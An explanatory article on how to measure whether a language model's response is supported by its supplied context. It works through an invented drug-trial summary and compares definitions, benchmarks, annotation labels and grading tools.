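# Measuring Whether a Model's Response Is Supported by the Context It Was Given

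## What groundedness is and how it differs from truth

Groundedness is how well the text given to a language model supports the factual content of the model's response. That text, called the context, may be a document the user pasted in, passages retrieved by a search, the earlier conversation, or the output of a tool such as a database query. Measuring groundedness means checking whether the context supports the response, which is a separate question from whether the response is true.

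Many research papers call this property faithfulness. According to arc42, a documentation project for software architects, Microsoft and Google each have a metric named groundedness, and Amazon calls a close equivalent faithfulness. The popular word "hallucination" is less useful because some people use it to mean a departure from the context and others use it to mean a falsehood. In *Hallucination-Free?*, an evaluation of AI tools for legal research, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) noted that one Thomson Reuters executive seemed to use the word only for invented cases and statutes, while another applied it to any plausible but false answer.

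A small invented example helps to keep these things apart. The context is a short report on a drug trial:

> The trial ran at three hospitals in Lyon from March to June 2025 and enrolled 412 adults. Median hospital stay was 6 days with the drug and 8 with placebo. Eleven patients withdrew.

A user asks for a summary, and the model responds with four sentences:

1. "The trial enrolled 412 adults in Lyon."
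2. "The median stay was two days shorter with the drug."
3. "It ran at three hospitals in France and ended in July 2025."
4. "Eleven patients withdrew because of side effects."

Sentence 1 restates the report, and sentence 2 follows from it by subtraction. Sentence 3 gives the wrong end date. The report supports only part of sentence 4, because it records that eleven patients withdrew but gives no reason. Sentence 4 therefore contains two claims. A claim is the smallest statement in a response that a reader can check by itself.

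### Grounded claims can be false, and true claims ungrounded

If the trial report contains a misprint and the hospitals really enrolled 421 adults, Sentence 1 is false but just as grounded, because the model reproduced the figure in the report it was given. If the eleven patients did leave because of side effects, and the model learned this in training from another account of the trial, Sentence 4 is entirely true but its second half is still ungrounded. With these two cases, the example fills every cell of the table.

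| | True in the world | False in the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The context supports it** | The median stay was two days shorter with the drug | The trial enrolled 412 adults (a misprint for 421) |
| **The context does not support it** | The patients withdrew because of side effects (known only from elsewhere) | The trial ended in July 2025 |

*How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a New York Times article that the Miami Herald reprinted in 2026, includes a real example for the top right cell. The journalist Thomas Germain published a joke blog post saying he had won a hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota that never took place. A day later, Google's search answer listed him first among tech journalists with a talent for competitive eating and cited the victory, so the answer was supported by its source but false. The same article has an example for the bottom right cell. When asked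 when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's list of inductees, which includes Ma, but answered that there was no record of his induction.

*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a paper on evaluating applications built on language models, also describes both mixed cells, though it counts misinterpreting a source as another way for a response to be grounded but incorrect. That seems to be a mistake, because a response that misreads its source is not supported by it and belongs in the bottom row.

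In *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, Webb (2026) graded 1,609 of Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above search results, on factual questions with known answers. About 91% contained the right answer. In 630 overviews (39%), the answer was right and the cited pages supported every claim, while in 842 (52%) the answer was right but at least one claim was unsupported. Some of those 842 will have a well-supported answer and an unsupported detail elsewhere, because "right" concerns only the question asked, while "supported" concerns everything in the overview. Of all the individual claims, 67% had support.

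There are other reasons to be cautious about these figures. Oumi sells the kind of checking model that did the grading. That model worked from the text fragments Google cited, though Google's system may have read more. Google also objected that the questions were unlike real searches and that some of the reference answers were wrong. These problems matter less for Webb's comparison of two versions of the product, since both faced the same 158 questions and the same grader. Truth and groundedness moved in opposite directions when Google switched from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, with correct overviews rising from 89% to 94% and overviews both correct and fully supported falling from 52% to 38%.

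They come apart between models as well. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, tested the same models on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document and, separately, on factual questions with no document, which a model must answer from memory. OpenAI's o3 beat Gemini 2.5 Flash on memory by 57% to 31% and lost to it on grounding by 36% to 70%. (The memory questions were chosen for difficulty, so a model's two scores are not comparable with each other. The gaps between models are.)

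An evaluator who wants to measure both groundedness and truth has to label both. In *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs*, Perez (2026) did this for questions about city neighbourhoods. Each model received a brief of computed facts about an area, and Perez labelled each claim in its answer by source (the brief or the model's training) and by whether it was correct. Perez points out that a test of correctness alone cannot distinguish a model that used the brief from one that ignored it and happened to be right.

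### Entailment and the "According to" test

A context is usually said to support a claim when it entails the claim, meaning that anyone who accepts the context must also accept the claim. Entailment may not hold in reverse. The trial report entails that the trial enrolled adults in Lyon, but someone could accept that sentence without accepting the rest of the report.

Research on language processing has often used a softer definition of entailment. *7th TEXTUAL ENTAILMENT CHALLENGE @ TAC 2011* (2011), the guidelines for a contest between automatic systems run by NIST, the US standards institute, gives the standard version: a text entails a hypothesis if a person reading the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. The word "typically" causes a problem with sentence 4. Many people who read that eleven patients left a drug trial would guess that side effects were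 the reason, so a grader using this definition might pass the sentence. But the report doesn't rule out other reasons, such as moving house, recovering early or having a change of mind. The stricter definition is a better guide to groundedness, provided it allows for ordinary language understanding, such as knowing that "it" in sentence 3 means the trial.

Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, put the strict version in symbols. Write D for the document, s for a sentence of the response, and ⊨ for "entails". Then:

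- D ⊨ s means that the document supports the sentence.
- D ⊨ ¬s means that the document contradicts it, ¬s being the denial of s.
- If neither holds, the document leaves the sentence open.

These correspond to the labels entailment, contradiction and neutral in natural language inference, the task of classifying how one text bears on another. The neutral class covers more than one kind of claim. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) separates neutral claims from refuted ones because a claim without support in the retrieved passages may still be true. The neutral class also includes claims that follow from the text only with an outside fact, as "hospitals in France" follows from "hospitals in Lyon" if the reader knows that Lyon is in France.

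Annotators rarely think in terms of entailment (⊨), and Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2023) gave them a plainer question in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. Under their framework, Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), a sentence s passes with respect to a source P if a generic hearer would, with a chosen level of confidence, affirm the statement "According to P, s".

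A sentence needs a definite meaning before anyone can apply the test to it. Rashkin and colleagues use a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, in which the system answers a question with "he was 25 years old". No one can check that sentence by itself. In the conversation, it means that George Harrison was 25 when "Wonderwall Music" came out, and the test applies to this spelled-out version, which linguists call the explicature. The source gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. A hearer can work out his age from those dates, so the sentence passes.

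The human raters worked in the same order. They first saw the response without the source and decided whether they could understand it. Hiding the source kept them strict, since a rater who can see it can fill the gaps in a muddled sentence without noticing. Then they saw the source and judged whether it fully supported everything in the response. A response failed if its wording was misleading, it left out important context, or it changed even a slight detail. The guidelines also suggest that raters imagine they wrote the source and ask whether they would accept the response as an accurate representation of it.

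Sentences 1 and 2 of the trial summary pass easily. "According to the report, the trial ended in July 2025" is plainly wrong, and the report's author would object to "According to the report, eleven patients withdrew because of side effects", even if side effects were the reason. Despite the misprint, "According to the report, the trial enrolled 412 adults" remains correct whatever the hospitals' own records show, because its opening words make it a claim about the report. Rashkin and colleagues intended this. They avoid judging whether a statement is factual and leave the quality of the source to other measures.

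The weak point is that no generic hearer exists, and real raters have different background knowledge. Ding and colleagues give the example of a summary that says the golfer Jack Nicklaus won six Masters titles, based on an article that mentions only green jackets. A golf fan would immediately affirm that the article supports the summary, while others would have to look up the connection.

### Misstating the source and adding to it

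*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) sorts ungrounded content by where it comes from. Intrinsic errors misrepresent material in the source document, while extrinsic errors add material that the document does not contain. In one example, the source article named Sadiq Khan as a candidate for mayor of London, and a summary called him a "former London mayor", which is an intrinsic error. Another summary dated the election to 2016, which is an extrinsic error because the article never gave the year, even though the date is correct.

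Maynez and colleagues had annotators check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles, written by four systems and by the BBC's own journalists. Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained words that all three annotators marked as ungrounded, as did 77% of the journalists' summaries. The journalists' ungrounded content was nearly all additions, which were presumably true because the journalists knew the story. The systems misstated the article far more often (17% to 20% of summaries, against 7%), and when the annotators fact-checked the best system's ungrounded summaries, they found that over 90% were wrong. Those systems are long obsolete. In 2025, Ding and colleagues found unfaithful content in only about 6% of GPT-5's summary sentences, though they used different documents and definitions.

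The journalists' 77% raises the unsettled question of whether a true addition should count against a summary. Maynez and colleagues thought such an addition acceptable if it made the summary better, but under the AIS test it fails regardless. The AIS rule is more practical for measurement. A rater who allows true additions has to find out which ones are true, and the score then mixes groundedness with truth, which can move in opposite directions.

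The intrinsic/extrinsic split is still in use, but its meaning has shifted. *HalluGuard* (2025) uses prompts to generate training examples for a small checking model. These prompts define an intrinsic error as a claim that contradicts the context and an extrinsic error as a claim that the context cannot verify. For example, a response might claim that "The eleven patients who withdrew were on placebo". Every element of this claim comes from the trial report, but nothing in the report confirms or contradicts the combination. The error is intrinsic by the 2020 definition and extrinsic by the one in *HalluGuard*, so figures for the two kinds of error are comparable only between studies that use the same definitions.

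The 2020 study also gave researchers a reason to build automatic graders on entailment. Maynez and colleagues compared several scores with the human labels for groundedness, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The output of an entailment classifier reached 0.43, while ROUGE, a traditional measure that counts words shared with a reference summary, reached at most 0.20. The entailment score's correlation with labels for truth was lower, at 0.26, as expected for a method that uses only the document.

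### Relevance and completeness

Maynez and colleagues recognized that a system could cheat an entailment score by copying the document's first sentence, which the document always entails. The result is perfectly grounded but may be useless. An answer can also be grounded but irrelevant, as when someone asks whether the drug shortened hospital stays and gets the reply "Eleven patients withdrew." "The trial enrolled 412 adults in Lyon", offered as a summary of the whole report, is grounded and relevant but incomplete, because it leaves out the result.

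Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) evaluators*, the documentation for a set of commercial grading tools, uses two terms from search engines, precision and recall, to explain groundedness and completeness. Groundedness is the precision aspect, which is whether the response stays within the context. Completeness is the recall aspect, which is whether the response includes what it should. A separate tool measures relevance to the question.

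A benchmark that scored only groundedness would reward evasive responses. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company "faced challenges". The financial report supports this response, but the response names no specific reasons. The benchmark therefore separately checks whether a response addresses the request, and counts a response that fails this check as inaccurate even if it is fully grounded.

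Clinical studies show that completeness can vary independently of correctness. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, eight clinicians at a Dutch hospital compared 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were AI-generated. The AI summaries were less complete than the physicians' summaries, but the two did not differ significantly in correctness.

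### Who measures groundedness, and why

Summarisation is the oldest use, because a summary is supposed to take its content from the document. The largest commercial use is probably retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives a model the best passages along with the user's question. A company that uses such a system with its own manuals or policies wants answers based only on them. Microsoft's grader also accepts the results of an AI agent's tool calls as context.

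Groundedness is also more practical to check than truth. Checking truth may require endless research, while checking groundedness requires two texts already at hand, the response and its context. A reader can also repeat the check. Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, asked about Google's overviews, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?"

This worry is acute for lawyers because a legal proposition needs an authority behind it. Magesh and colleagues found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which the companies had marketed as avoiding hallucination, hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. That count includes answers that were true but "misgrounded", such as a correct statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Their standard is stricter than the usual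 one. If the search step retrieves a case from the wrong jurisdiction and the model follows it exactly, the answer is grounded in the ordinary sense, but Magesh and colleagues still mark it as misgrounded because a lawyer could not rely on it. In *Measuring the Groundedness of Legal Question-Answering Systems*, Trautmann, Ostapuk and colleagues (2024) use the ordinary sense and want an automatic check fast enough to run after each answer, so that a bad answer can be sent to a human or back to the model.

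In medicine the context is often the only evidence there is, since no reference work records what a patient told a doctor. *Patient-Centered Summarization Framework for AI Clinical Summarization* therefore checks summaries against the transcript of the consultation and treats anything not in it as a hallucination. Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, looked for inaccuracies and hallucinations separately, a distinction similar to the one between misstating the source and adding to it. Even low rates of hallucination can matter. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians reviewed 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. They found hallucinations at a rate of 1.47% and omissions at more than twice that rate.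 Of the hallucinations, 44% were serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment.

### Two statistics: balanced accuracy and Cohen's kappa

When most claims are supported, as they now usually are, accuracy can make a poor grader (any automated system that outputs a groundedness label or score) look good. If 90 of 100 claims are supported, a grader that labels every claim supported without reading it has an accuracy of 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the accuracy on supported claims and the accuracy on unsupported ones. Here those are 100% and 0%, so the balanced accuracy is 50%, the same as for a coin toss.

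To choose prompts for their benchmark's graders, Jacovi and colleagues tested several on about 400 human-labeled responses, most of them grounded. With one prompt, GPT-4o reached an accuracy of 83.7% but passed 98.4% of the ungrounded responses, giving a balanced accuracy of almost exactly 50%. Another prompt had a lower accuracy, 80.5%, but a balanced accuracy of about 75%. Choosing by plain accuracy would have favored the first prompt, even though it did about as well as chance at telling grounded responses from ungrounded ones.

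Agreement between two human raters has the same problem. Suppose they label 100 claims as follows:

| | Rater B: supported | Rater B: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: supported** | 85 | 5 |
| **Rater A: unsupported** | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 claims. But each of them says "supported" 90% of the time, and two people who did that at random would agree often as well: on "supported" in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and on "unsupported" in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, which makes 82%. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room the raters' actual agreement fills:

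κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the level of agreement expected by chance. If each rater had called half the claims supported, chance agreement would have been 50%, and the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80. The actual kappa was lower, which fits how often the raters disagreed about unsupported claims, the ones that matter most to an evaluator. Of the 15 claims that at least one rater called unsupported, both raters called five unsupported.

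## Deciding what counts as supported

Careful raters often disagree because they accept different things as support. For *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) asked eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting hallucinations, to mark up 660 summaries by ten language models. When the annotators worked alone, their agreement was sometimes no better than chance, but it improved a lot after they discussed their differences. The summaries were harder than usual to judge because Bao and colleagues picked passages on which automated graders disagreed. But the kinds of sentence that raters disagree about are ordinary, and an evaluator needs a rule for each.

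### Paraphrase, arithmetic and inference

Paraphrase is the easiest case, since a summary should use its own words. It still helps to write down that paraphrase counts as supported. Langfuse's *How to evaluate RAG faithfulness with LLM-as-a-judge*, a guide from a company that makes monitoring tools, warns that an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to grade responses) will otherwise score correct summaries too low.

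Arithmetic, such as the subtraction behind sentence 2 of the trial summary, is nearly as safe, but a calculation can rest on assumptions that the context doesn't support. The report gives medians, so "Patients on the drug stayed two days less on average" is a different claim to most readers, who take "average" to mean the mean. "In all, 401 patients completed the trial" is a correct subtraction (412 − 11), but it assumes that withdrawal was the only way to leave. Some patients may have died or lost touch with the hospital.

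Evaluators differ more over inference. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) counts a source as supporting a statement only if it "unambiguously contains or explicitly entails" the same information. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates test conversations for LLM judges, also accepts reasonable inferences from several statements together, even if no single sentence in the context states the conclusion.

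*When to Remember, When to Abstain* (2026), on AI agents that keep memories of their users, goes further and accepts conclusions that the evidence makes likely. If a user has booked three hiking holidays, the agent may record an interest in hiking, because several independent signals support it. It may not record a belief in protecting wild places unless the user has stated that belief or given something up for it. The bookings don't entail even the interest, since a friend may have chosen the holidays, so this rule is close to the "most likely true" standard in NIST's guidelines. That seems reasonable for a user profile, where few things worth remembering are certain. But "because of side effects" in sentence 4 would fail even this rule, because the patients' withdrawal is only a single weak signal of the reason.

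### Common and specialist knowledge

Hardly anyone would object to "in France" in sentence 3, although the report mentions only Lyon. *VAKRA* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that answer questions with database tools and document searches, treats such claims as a matter of degree. Under its grading prompt, a claim is grounded if it follows from the document by trivial common-sense reasoning, and partially grounded if it needs common sense of a less trivial kind. (A response that mixes grounded and ungrounded claims is simply ungrounded.)

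The prompt gives no way to tell trivial from non-trivial. *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* (2026), a test of common-sense reasoning, has a usable definition: common sense is what one could reasonably expect an average adult to know without formal education, technical expertise or domain-specific facts. Lyon's location is still a doubtful case under this definition, because adults in France know it but many people elsewhere learned it at school or never learned it.

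Reliance on outside knowledge is also easy to overlook. *Faithfulness*, a documentation page for the open-source evaluation toolkit Ragas, includes an example in which the response gives the date of "the first superbowl". The context never mentions a Super Bowl, but it gives the date of the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game". The example shows a perfect score of 1.0, although only a reader who knows about American football would recognize the two as the same event. Langfuse's guide warns that LLM judges tend to mark true statements as supported unless the prompt explicitly forbids outside knowledge.

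Human annotators also disagree about claims that depend on specialist knowledge, such as a golf summary that changes Jack Nicklaus's six green jackets to six Masters titles. In a pilot for FaithBench, European sports terms gave the annotators so much trouble that Bao and colleagues removed the passages containing them. Ding and colleagues kept their golf example, but they ask annotators whether the claim needs any outside fact, rather than whether that fact is common enough to take for granted. Claims that need an outside fact get a separate label.

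### VeriGray's labels

That label is from VeriGray, the benchmark that Ding and colleagues built from 412 summaries containing 2,044 sentences. D is again the document, s is a sentence of the summary, and ⊨ means "entails". E is world knowledge from outside the document, and E ∪ D is the document combined with that knowledge.

| Label | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No-Fact | s states no fact | "Would you like to learn more?" |
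| Explicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, and D has an equivalent for every event, relation and state in s | A jet's flight recorder "was opened in Moscow on Friday", as in the article |
| Implicitly-Supported | D ⊨ s, but D lacks some of those equivalents | Eugene was not the first city to get the athletics championships without a bidding contest (the article mentions that Osaka did in 2007) |
| Contradicting | D ⊨ ¬s | The fighter Conor McGregor is making his eighth title defence (in the article, his opponent is) |
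| Out-Dependent | D ⊭ s, but E ∪ D ⊨ s | Nicklaus won the Masters six times |
| Fabricated | D ⊭ s, D ⊭ ¬s and E ∪ D ⊭ s | The golfer Camilo Villegas tied a record with two holes-in-one (the record was for all players' holes-in-one that day) |
| Ambiguous | Different readings of s or D lead to different labels | See "Ambiguous wording" below |

The annotators follow a decision tree. They set aside a sentence that states no fact. If the document alone entails the sentence, they check whether it does so explicitly or implicitly. If it doesn't, they look for a contradiction and search the web for facts that, together with the document, would entail the sentence. An annotator who chooses Out-Dependent has to cite a reliable web page so that others can check the decision. A sentence that meets none of these conditions is labeled Fabricated. If a sentence has several plausible readings, the annotator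 follows the tree for each one and keeps all the resulting labels.

A claim can be supported, contradicted, dependent on outside knowledge (Out-Dependent) or invented (Fabricated). In the trial summary, "in France" depends on outside knowledge, the report contradicts "July 2025", and "because of side effects" is invented. VeriGray labels whole sentences, and a sentence with one false part is false, so sentence 3 would be labeled Contradicting.

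The definitions are clear but give odd results in some edge cases. E excludes knowledge of language, which annotators may use freely, so a golf fan could argue that "wearing a green jacket" simply means winning the Masters. "The trial ran in Germany" is labeled Fabricated because the Contradicting label depends on the document alone, and showing that the claim conflicts with the report requires the outside fact that Lyon is in France. An evaluator would probably want to treat it as a contradiction.

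A larger difficulty is that E ∪ D entails everything that E entails by itself, so a true statement can be Out-Dependent even if it has nothing to do with interpreting the document. If one of the Lyon hospitals had published a page attributing the eleven withdrawals to side effects, an annotator who found it would have to change the label of sentence 4 from Fabricated to Out-Dependent. The label would then cover both explaining what a green jacket is and adding a new fact about the patients, which seem to be different ways of using outside information.

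About 74% of the sentences were faithful (61% explicitly and 13% implicitly supported), and about 15% were unfaithful, most of them Fabricated. Another 9% were Out-Dependent, meaning they relied on outside knowledge, and fewer than 1% were Ambiguous. An evaluator would report about 24% of sentences as ungrounded if they counted Out-Dependent sentences as unsupported, and about 15% if they accepted them.

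The choice of counting rule matters more for some models than for others. GPT-5's failure rate is 6%, or 22% if the 16% of its sentences labeled Out-Dependent or Ambiguous also count as failures. Only DeepSeek-V3 matched that 16% share. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest unfaithful share (3%) and the small model Qwen3-8B the highest (32%). These models are all out of date, and the documents came from FaithBench's deliberately difficult collection, so the gap between the two ways of counting is more informative than the rates themselves.

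### Who decides whether a true addition is welcome

The use of a separate label for true additions predates VeriGray. In *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021), two annotators marked errors in 600 news summaries by BART and PEGASUS, two early summarisation models. They labelled a detail "world knowledge" instead of an extrinsic error if the article lacked it but Wikipedia confirmed it. In one summary, which mentioned "Wayne Rooney's testimonial game against Manchester City", the footballer's first name was a true addition but the opponent was an error.

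Cao and Wang argued that evaluators should treat the two differently, partly because models behaved differently when producing them. BART assigned a probability of 0.92 to "Wayne" but only 0.10 to the first token of "Manchester City". A rule that counts both as hallucinations ignores this difference in the model's confidence. Annotators who separated the two still had limited agreement, with a multi-rater kappa of 0.35 on one set of articles and 0.45 on the other.

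Bao and colleagues brought the reader into the definition. FaithBench has three labels for suspect passages:

- **Benign:** clearly a hallucination, but one that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports, so that a reader finds it acceptable or welcome.
- **Questionable:** not clearly a hallucination, because the answer may depend on whom one asks.
- **Unwanted:** a clear hallucination that is not benign. It may contradict the passage, or add something that is neither in the passage nor true.

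The argument for the Benign label is that people often like what a model adds. A newcomer to golf learns more from "six Masters titles" than from "six green jackets", and a measure that counts the explanation as a defect will favour models that leave it out. The label also changes how models compare. When only Unwanted content counted as a failure, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed on 49% of the summaries and Qwen2.5-7B on 70%. When Questionable and Benign content also counted, both failed on 84%. Claude fell from fourth place among the ten models to a tie for seventh, because the worst content annotators found in 21% of its summaries was Benign.

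Ding and colleagues object that these definitions are too vague for annotators to apply consistently. Readers differ in what they welcome, and "whom you ask" doesn't give annotators a usable criterion. They cite a summary that mentions the 2014 Booker Prize, although the source passage says only that the prize was in its 46th year. Every FaithBench annotator marked the summary as consistent, apparently without noticing that the date came from outside the passage. FaithBench's own agreement figures also suggest that the definitions are hard to apply consistently. On Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa and interpreted the same way, the annotators reached 0.75 on the clear classes (consistent and Unwanted). The figure fell to 0.68 when Benign content counted as consistent, and to 0.58 when Questionable was treated as a separate class.

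Ding and colleagues are probably right about consistency, because an annotator can point to a web page as evidence but has nothing similar to show for what a typical reader would welcome. However, their label doesn't indicate whether the addition is desirable, which differs between a golf article and a hospital discharge summary. It makes sense to have annotators record where the support for each claim comes from and let whoever runs the application decide later whether claims that rely on outside knowledge count against the score.

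### Ambiguous wording

Some sentences can't be given a single label because they are ambiguous. A summary in VeriGray mentions a factory that was "relocated from Xiamen due to pollution concerns and protests in 2007". The source article supports this if 2007 is the date of the protests, but not if it is the date of the move.

Annotators can be too quick to call a summary ambiguous. In another of FaithBench's passages, Turkey insists that a Russian jet ignored warnings to leave "its airspace", and a summary changes this to Syrian airspace. All of FaithBench's annotators marked the summary as Unwanted. Ding and colleagues relabelled it as Ambiguous, arguing that "its" has more than one reading. In the sentence they quote, "its" most naturally means Turkey's, so the original annotators seem to have been right.

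*AmbiFC* (Glockner and colleagues, 2024), a fact-checking dataset of claims written by people, uses many crowd workers to address ambiguity. Ding and colleagues note that it covers only ambiguity of language, not disagreements about outside knowledge, and offer their own definitions as a cheaper alternative. Two annotators may both see the same reading of a sentence and miss the other, so the figure of under 1% for Ambiguous sentences may be too low.

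Staliunaite and Vlachos (2025) argue in *Dis2Dis* that an explanation is more useful than a label where disagreement is genuine. They rewrite the claim to spell out an interpretation that the evidence clearly supports. For example, if the trial summary had contained "Patients on the drug left two days earlier", they might have left the hospital or the trial. The claim could be rewritten as "Patients on the drug had a median hospital stay two days shorter", which the report supports. When measuring support, though, rewriting hides a fault in the original claim. That claim would fail the "According to" test if its wording misled people. An evaluator who rewrites claims should therefore keep a record of the changes.

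### Overstatement, lost hedges and reported speech

A response can get every name and number right and still claim too much. For example, a summary might drop the "may" from a report's statement that a drug "may" shorten hospital stays. The trial report contains no such hedge, but "The drug shortens hospital stays" would still overstate its findings, because the medians from one trial do not establish a general effect.

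Ding and colleagues instruct LLM judges to allow a sentence to be weaker or less certain than the document, but to label a stronger or more certain one Fabricated. This follows from entailment, because "412 adults" entails "more than 400 adults" but not the reverse. Weak statements can also mislead. If a report says that eleven patients withdrew, "At least one patient withdrew" follows from it, but most readers would think that only one or two did. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2025) therefore has a label for claims that significantly understate the evidence, and counts them as unsupported.

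Their audit also gives an idea of how much the threshold for overstatement matters. Three LLM judges, given the same instructions and the text of the videos, checked 11,943 claims for which Gemini 2.5 Pro had cited a YouTube video. The share they rated unsupported ranged from 3.7% to 18.7%, depending on the judge. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello attribute much of the difference to GPT-5.2's stricter view of overstatement. A human annotator checked 102 of the claims and accepted 12 that GPT-5.2 had flagged. All three judges had the same written definition, so a definition alone doesn't fix the threshold. Examples on either side of it would probably help more.

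*From Evidence to Judgment* (2025), a paper on conflicting documents, uses a deliberately generous prompt that counts a specific instance as support for a general claim. This works when the claim is just vaguer than the evidence, as when a trial in Lyon supports "a trial in a city". But the rule is too generous when the claim covers more cases, because it lets one trial support a claim about every patient who takes the drug.

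Reported speech raises a similar problem, because "Russia says the jet was in Syrian airspace" does not entail that the jet was there. But Ding and colleagues treat a quotation with a clear source as reliable, by analogy with citations in academic papers, and let a summary state its content with confidence. The summary must convey uncertainty only when the source is anonymous. Applied literally, this rule would allow a summary to report one government's side of a dispute as fact, as long as the article named that government. The article's writer would surely object to "According to the article, the jet was in Syrian airspace". Keeping the attribution is therefore the safer rule, and naming the speaker takes only two or three words.

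### Sentences with no factual content

Greetings, offers of help and remarks such as "good question" contain nothing to check. VeriGray's No-Fact label also covers notes about the summary itself, such as a model's remark that it left out an athlete's gold medal as irrelevant. Counting such sentences as supported would let a model raise its score by adding more of them.

Statements that something is missing from the context are harder to judge. A response might include "The report does not say why the patients withdrew", which is true and useful. Langfuse advises evaluators not to treat statements of inability as claims, because penalising them punishes honesty. Under VAKRA's prompt, a claim that information is missing is grounded only if the context really lacks it. RankJudge ignores such claims unless the context directly contradicts them.

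The difference matters for answers like Google's about Yo-Yo Ma, which reported no record of his induction while linking to a list that included him. A judge that skipped every statement of inability might never check that answer, but it fails under the rules of VAKRA and RankJudge. VAKRA's rule is better where users depend on being told that something isn't there, although it requires the judge to search the whole context.

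### Supported, or only not contradicted

In all these cases, a claim passes only if the context supports it. A laxer rule also passes every claim that the context neither supports nor contradicts.

| Claim in the trial summary | Label | Must be supported | Must not be contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The median stay was two days shorter with the drug | Supported | Passes | Passes |
| The trial ran in France | Outside-knowledge | Fails, unless the rule admits common knowledge | Passes |
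| The trial ended in July 2025 | Contradicted | Fails | Fails |
| The patients withdrew because of side effects | Invented | Fails | Passes |

Most current evaluation tools require the context to support a claim. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* counts a claim as grounded only if the supplied facts "wholly" entail it. Databricks' *RetrievalGroundedness judge* assesses whether the context factually supports the response. Arize's evaluator checks for information that the context contradicts or does not support, and Ragas counts the claims that a judge can infer from the context.

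DeepEval, an open-source testing framework, is the exception. Its documentation page *Faithfulness* defines a claim as truthful by default if it "does not contradict any facts" in the retrieved context. Unverifiable claims fail only if the user turns on an option called `penalize_ambiguous_claims`. The FAQ on the same page contradicts this by saying that only supported claims earn credit and that a true fact missing from the context counts as unfaithful, so a user who reads only the FAQ will misunderstand the default score. The page for DeepEval's *Turn Faithfulness*, the version for conversations, has the same inconsistency.

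*Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, by a developer writing as eyanpen, describes a system that gave a detailed technical answer about mobile networks although its search had found little more than tables of contents. The judge could not verify any of the answer's 20 claims but found no contradictions, so the score was (20 − 0)/20 = 1.00. With the option turned on, it would have been (20 − 0 − 20)/20 = 0. This is one developer's report, but the arithmetic follows from the scoring rule. The less a context contains, the less a response can contradict, and with an empty context every response would get a perfect score. The option does not fully fix this, since eyanpen's judge also marked a reasonable summary of detailed passages as unverifiable.

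DeepEval also has a newer mode, in which a model named Jev answers separate questions about support (weight 2), contradiction (weight 1) and the overall degree of grounding (weight 1). If a response consists entirely of invented claims that contradict nothing, the correct scores are 0, 1 and 0, and their weighted mean is (2 × 0 + 1 × 1 + 1 × 0)/4 = 0.25. The default mode gives the same response 1.00, and both modes use the same metric name.

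The laxer rule is useful when a model should draw on knowledge outside the context. For a tutor discussing a textbook chapter, for example, the main worry is that it might contradict the book. But this rule measures contradiction, and calling that groundedness can cause confusion.

### When the context contradicts itself

Retrieved passages often come from different documents and may conflict. Suppose a search returns the trial report and an early draft that puts enrolment at 418 instead of 412. Under VAKRA's prompt, a claim that restates part of the document is grounded even if it contradicts another part. The judge in *From Evidence to Judgment* also checks only for support and ignores conflicts between documents. Both "412 adults" and "418 adults" pass under either prompt. DeepEval's default rule is otherwise more lenient, but taken literally it rejects both claims, since each contradicts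 a fact in the context.

Formal definitions don't help when the context contradicts itself. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement and its denial, which would make every claim both supported and contradicted. Ding and colleagues removed self-contradictory documents from VeriGray, and Bao and colleagues removed such passages from FaithBench after finding many in their pilot. We can therefore learn little from either benchmark about how a grader handles conflicting sources.

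When a draft and a final report in the context give different figures, the most useful response gives the final report's figure and mentions the draft's. A rule that checks only for support would score a response with either figure alone just as highly. The evaluator has to decide which source takes precedence or require the response to disclose the conflict.

### What a written rule must record

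Annotators and LLM judges will settle all these questions somehow, and without a written rule each will do so differently. For summaries of the trial report, a reasonable rule might be:

1. **Basic test.** Pass a claim only if the report supports it. The absence of a contradiction is not enough.
2. **Inference.** Accept paraphrase, arithmetic and any conclusion that must hold if the report is correct. Reject likely guesses, including guesses about causes.
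3. **Outside knowledge.** Give claims that need it a separate label and note the missing fact and where to find it. State in advance whether they count against the score.
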